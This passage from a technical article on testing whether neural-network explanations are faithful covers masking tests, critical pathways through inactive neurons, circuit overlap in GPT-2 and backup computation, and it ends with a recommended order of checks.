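| 90% | 5.7% | 50.9% | 37.6% |

The neurons that nearly every path shares are the most consistent part of the explanation, but they aren't enough to reproduce the decisions. In the digit network, the last column rises from 2.3% to 59.8%. Trimming an explanation to the neurons that recur would improve its consistency score but remove neurons required for the network's decisions on particular pictures.

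In the ImageNet network, by contrast, masking all but the shared neurons changes 1.7% of predictions at all four settings, even though the shared set shrinks from 41.5% to 17.7% of the network. Strangely, one mask for a whole class changes fewer predictions than masks made for individual pictures, which changed 12.5% while keeping 41.1% of the neurons. One possible reason is that the mask itself determines the class, so a network left with only the neurons that favour "carton" might predict "carton" for any picture.

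The earlier artificial network shows that this can happen. It has four equally active channels, with weights (3, 1, 0, 0) for "cat" and (0, 0, 1, 3) for "dog". When it predicts "cat", the path is channel 1. Keeping only channel 1 gives a cat score of 3 and a dog score of 0, so the prediction stays "cat". Masking channel 1 gives scores of 1 and 4, so the prediction changes to "dog". Both masking results are perfect, although the network can't tell a cat from a dog. They show that channel 1 supports the cat score, but not that anything in the picture caused the prediction. One control is to keep only the cat path while showing the network pictures of dogs. If it still predicts "cat", the mask is determining the prediction.

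### Paths through inactive neurons

A set of neurons can also reproduce a network's decision through a different computation from the one the network used. *Neural Response Interpretation through the Lens of Critical Pathways* (Khakzar, Baselizadeh and colleagues, 2021) studied methods that look for the smallest set of neurons that preserves the output. These methods mask the other neurons, and masking one neuron can switch on another.

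Suppose neurons A and B have activations of 2 and 3. Neuron D computes A − B and replaces negative results with zero. Neuron E copies B. The score is E + 1.5 × D.

| Neurons left in place | A | B | D | E | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 2 | 3 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| A and D only | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 3 |

The network used B and E. On the original input, D was inactive and A affected nothing except D. The set {A, D} still preserves the score exactly when the other neurons are masked, so $K = 1$ and doesn't reveal the mistake. Masking A and D in the original network does reveal it, because the score doesn't change and $R = 1$.

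Khakzar and colleagues tested VGG16 on 1,000 ImageNet pictures, keeping 10% of the neurons. They first built a deliberately bad search, which repeatedly removed the least important neuron but never an inactive one. About 69% of the neurons it kept had been inactive on the original picture. This constructed worst case proves that preserving the output isn't a sufficient criterion.

They also tested a published method, distillation guided routing, which puts an adjustable gate on every neuron and trains the gates to preserve the prediction while closing as many as possible. When all gates started open, as in the original version, about 8% of the selected neurons had been inactive. Starting the gates at random made the paths worse. Earlier work had reported that paths found this way differ between classes, so class differences didn't reveal the problem.

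They instead select neurons by contribution. One version multiplies a neuron's activation by the gradient of the output with respect to it. Another, integrated gradients, averages the gradient as the activation rises from zero to its actual value. Both give an inactive neuron a contribution of zero, which excludes it. Xie and colleagues' paths should also exclude inactive neurons, at least with the simplest form of relevance propagation, where a neuron's share is proportional to its activation.

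Excluding inactive neurons doesn't prove that the remaining ones matter, so Khakzar and colleagues looked for other evidence. They kept only the 2% of neurons on a path selected for a picture of figs, then generated an image that maximised the network's output. The image showed figs when the path was selected by the neurons' contributions, but mostly noise when it was selected to preserve the output, though guided routing with open gates did better.

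A larger experiment used the paths to rank pixels and tested the ranking with ROAR, which removes increasing numbers of the highest-ranked pixels, retrains the network after each removal, and measures its accuracy. Lower accuracy means that the ranking had found pixels the network needed.

| Ranking of pixels | Area under the accuracy curve, CIFAR-10 | Area under the accuracy curve, Birdsnap |
|---|---|---|
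| Integrated gradients on pixels | 0.741 | 0.242 |
| Integrated gradients on neurons, then the path's gradient | 0.574 | 0.099 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.584 | 0.096 |

The ranking improved greatly, to about the level of Grad-CAM, when neurons were selected first. This supports the contribution-based paths indirectly, since the experiment tests the pixels derived from a path, not the path's neurons.

### Overlap between circuits

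Comparing two explanations by how many parts they share is also a poor substitute for testing either one. Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024), in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, examined circuits in GPT-2 small, an early language model with 32,491 connections between its components. They measured faithfulness with pairs of sentences. For example, "The keys on the cabinet" calls for "are", and "The key on the cabinet" calls for "is". They ran the model on the first sentence but gave every connection outside the circuit the value it takes for the second. If $b$ and $b'$ are the full model's results on the two sentences and $m$ is the circuit's result, the faithfulness is

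$$\frac{m - b'}{b - b'}.$$

This is the ratio $K$ with the second sentence as the baseline instead of zero.

A circuit can contain nearly all the right components and still be unfaithful. In one task, the model reads that Mary and John visited a shop and that John then handed someone some milk, and it has to supply the name "Mary". One automatic method produced a circuit for this task with at least 90% of the components that researchers had identified by hand, but its faithfulness was 0%. On a task about verb agreement, the same method's circuits at one size overlapped more with a reference circuit than a newer method's did, but were much less faithful. The less faithful circuits probably lacked one crucial connection, from the input to the first processing block, which had little effect on the overlap score because Jaccard similarity gives every connection equal weight.

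Hanna and colleagues also tested circuits on each other's tasks. The overlap between two circuits' components correlated strongly with their faithfulness on each other's tasks, at 0.86, mainly because very similar circuits work on each other's tasks and very different ones don't. Moderate overlap was a much weaker guide to faithfulness. The circuit for completing "diamonds, and other" with "gems" had an overlap of 0.58 with the circuit for completing "Tirana, the capital of" with "Albania". The gems circuit had a faithfulness of 0.61 on the capitals task, but the capitals circuit had only 0.2 on the gems task. A symmetric measure such as overlap can't show this difference, which probably arises because the gems circuit is much larger.

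The class tests have the same limitation. Paths for robins and bramblings could share most of their neurons and still lack the few that each species needs. Running the network on bramblings with only the robin path in place would test directly whether the shared neurons are enough.

Li and Subramani combined consistency with a masking test that controls for size. They compared the model's accuracy after disabling a task's circuit with its accuracy after disabling a random set of other units, equal in number and type:

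$$\text{necessity} = \frac{\text{accuracy without the random set} - \text{accuracy without the circuit}}{\text{accuracy of the intact model}}.$$

If the model's accuracy is 80% intact, 60% without the random set and 20% without the circuit, necessity is 0.5.

A circuit's consistency did not reliably indicate its necessity. For evaluating logical expressions such as "true and (false or true)", the same large components recurred from example to example, but disabling them did little more damage than disabling random ones. Single-neuron circuits, despite their low consistency, generally had higher necessity than component circuits. In a separate model that Li and Subramani followed through training, consistency was highest near the beginning and then declined, but the model performed at about chance for most of training, so consistency can be high even when a model can't do the task.

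### Same predictions, different explanations

Recent evidence suggests that a network's behaviour does not determine its explanations. If so, comparing its explanations with those of other networks that behave in the same way would not work as an alternative to masking.

*Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* compared 93,510 pairs of models across 24 data sets, where the models in each pair made the same predictions. In 35.4% of the comparisons, the rank correlation between the two models' SHAP explanations was below 0.5. In one illustration, two models both rate a defendant as high-risk, but one explanation gives most weight to prior convictions and the other to age. Both explanations may be correct, because two models can agree on every recorded case and still respond differently to the altered cases that SHAP uses to estimate importance.

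Re Depaolini and Hasson (2026), in *Non-Identifiability of Explanations from Model Behavior in Deep Networks*, found a similar pattern in models that predict how authentic people will judge an AI-generated image to be. They trained ten versions of each of six network designs. Several designs reached about 80% of the accuracy that the noise in the ratings allows. In these designs, heatmaps were mostly stable when the same design was retrained, but agreed only weakly between designs. The VGG models predicted authenticity largely by tracking image quality.

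Agreement with another model is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for faithfulness. An evaluator has to intervene in the network that made the decision.

### How masking can mislead

Setting neurons to zero can put a network into a state that never occurs in normal use. Hanna and colleagues note that the network may then fail even if the masked parts were unimportant. Replacing activations with their average over many inputs, or with their values for a similar input, is usually less disruptive. Li and Subramani compared zeros with averages and found that the drops in accuracy correlated at 0.97 for large components, but at only 0.80 to 0.86 for single neurons. The circuit-finding method mattered much more than whether they used zeros or averages. For large components, the average necessity was 0.56 with one method and 0.11 with the other, and using averages instead of zeros raised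 these figures by only 0.03.

Retraining the network on masked pictures, as in Khakzar and colleagues' pixel experiment, accustoms it to the gaps, but the retrained network is a different one and may have learned to use other features. Tan's *Evaluating Sensitivity Consistency of Explanations* raises this objection and proposes another check. It masks random regions of a picture thousands of times and estimates how strongly each region affects the prediction and the explanation. A high rank correlation between the two sets of estimates means that the prediction and the explanation respond to the same regions. The method can also mask groups of weights. However, it still relies on unnatural inputs, and an explanation that only repeats the predicted class could get some credit because it would change whenever the prediction did.

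Backup computation is a harder problem. When researchers disable one part of a network, other parts may take over its work, so a part that the intact network relied on can appear unimportant. *Slaying the Hydra* (2026) points out that faithfulness in the narrow sense, the ratio $K$, measures how much performance a circuit can support, not how much the intact model depends on it. The paper therefore adds a measure of the damage from removing the circuit, which reaches 1 when removal does as much harm as replacing all the candidate components. It also gives more weight to small circuits. Removal tests can still underestimate a circuit's role if the backup lies outside it. Masking pairs or larger groups of parts helps, as it did in the twelve-layer network, but there are too many combinations to test them all.

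Different faithfulness measures can also give different results for the same circuit. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) studied models whose weights are mostly zero, which makes their circuits easier to read. The circuits performed well when the researchers replaced everything outside them with average values, but they weren't fully faithful under causal scrubbing, a stricter test that replaces activations with those from other inputs that should be equivalent if the explanation is right. In early experiments, good scores were easier to get by replacing activations with values from a contrasting input, but the researchers found the resulting circuits unsatisfying. A claim that a circuit is faithful should therefore name the test and the replacement values.

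Causal scrubbing also suggests a way to connect faithfulness with consistency. If the classifier's decisions on two cat pictures have the same explanation, swapping the activations in that explanation between the pictures should leave both scores nearly unchanged. A large change would show that the same explanation had been given for two different computations.

### Combining the two kinds of evidence

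An explanation can be faithful or unfaithful whether it passes or fails the class tests:

| | Faithful | Unfaithful |
|---|---|---|
| **Passes the class tests** | The critical decision paths of VGG16 on CIFAR-10 at α = 0.8, as far as masking can show | A rule that credits the whole score to a channel chosen by the predicted class |
| **Fails the class tests** | The correct explanation of a classifier that recognises some horses by shape and others by a tag | A method that splits each score among the channels at random, with a new split for every picture |

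The random method also passes the sum check, which is one reason not to stop there. Since class scores are hard to interpret without knowing whether the explanation is faithful, it makes sense to run the checks in this order:

1. **Check the sum**, if the explanation consists of contributions. This is cheap, and a failure usually points to a mistake in the calculation or a poor approximation.
2. **Mask the named parts**, and compare the effect with that of masking other sets of the same size. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026) gives a good example. It compared the 20 highest-ranked connections of a circuit with 100 random sets of 20 drawn from the next 180 ranks, and with consecutive blocks of 20 from the same range. None of the alternatives did as much damage in any model.
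3. **Mask everything else**, and report the size of what is left. Keeping one class's path while showing pictures of another class reveals whether the mask determines the prediction.
4. **Repeat the masking with different replacement values**, and mask parts in groups as well as singly to look for backups.
5. **Run the class tests** on held-out pictures, with a target class that doesn't reveal the label and with the controls for similar pictures and untrained networks.
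6. **If a faithful explanation fails**, look for several strategies within a class or shared logic between classes, and use masking again to test whichever of these the explanations suggest.
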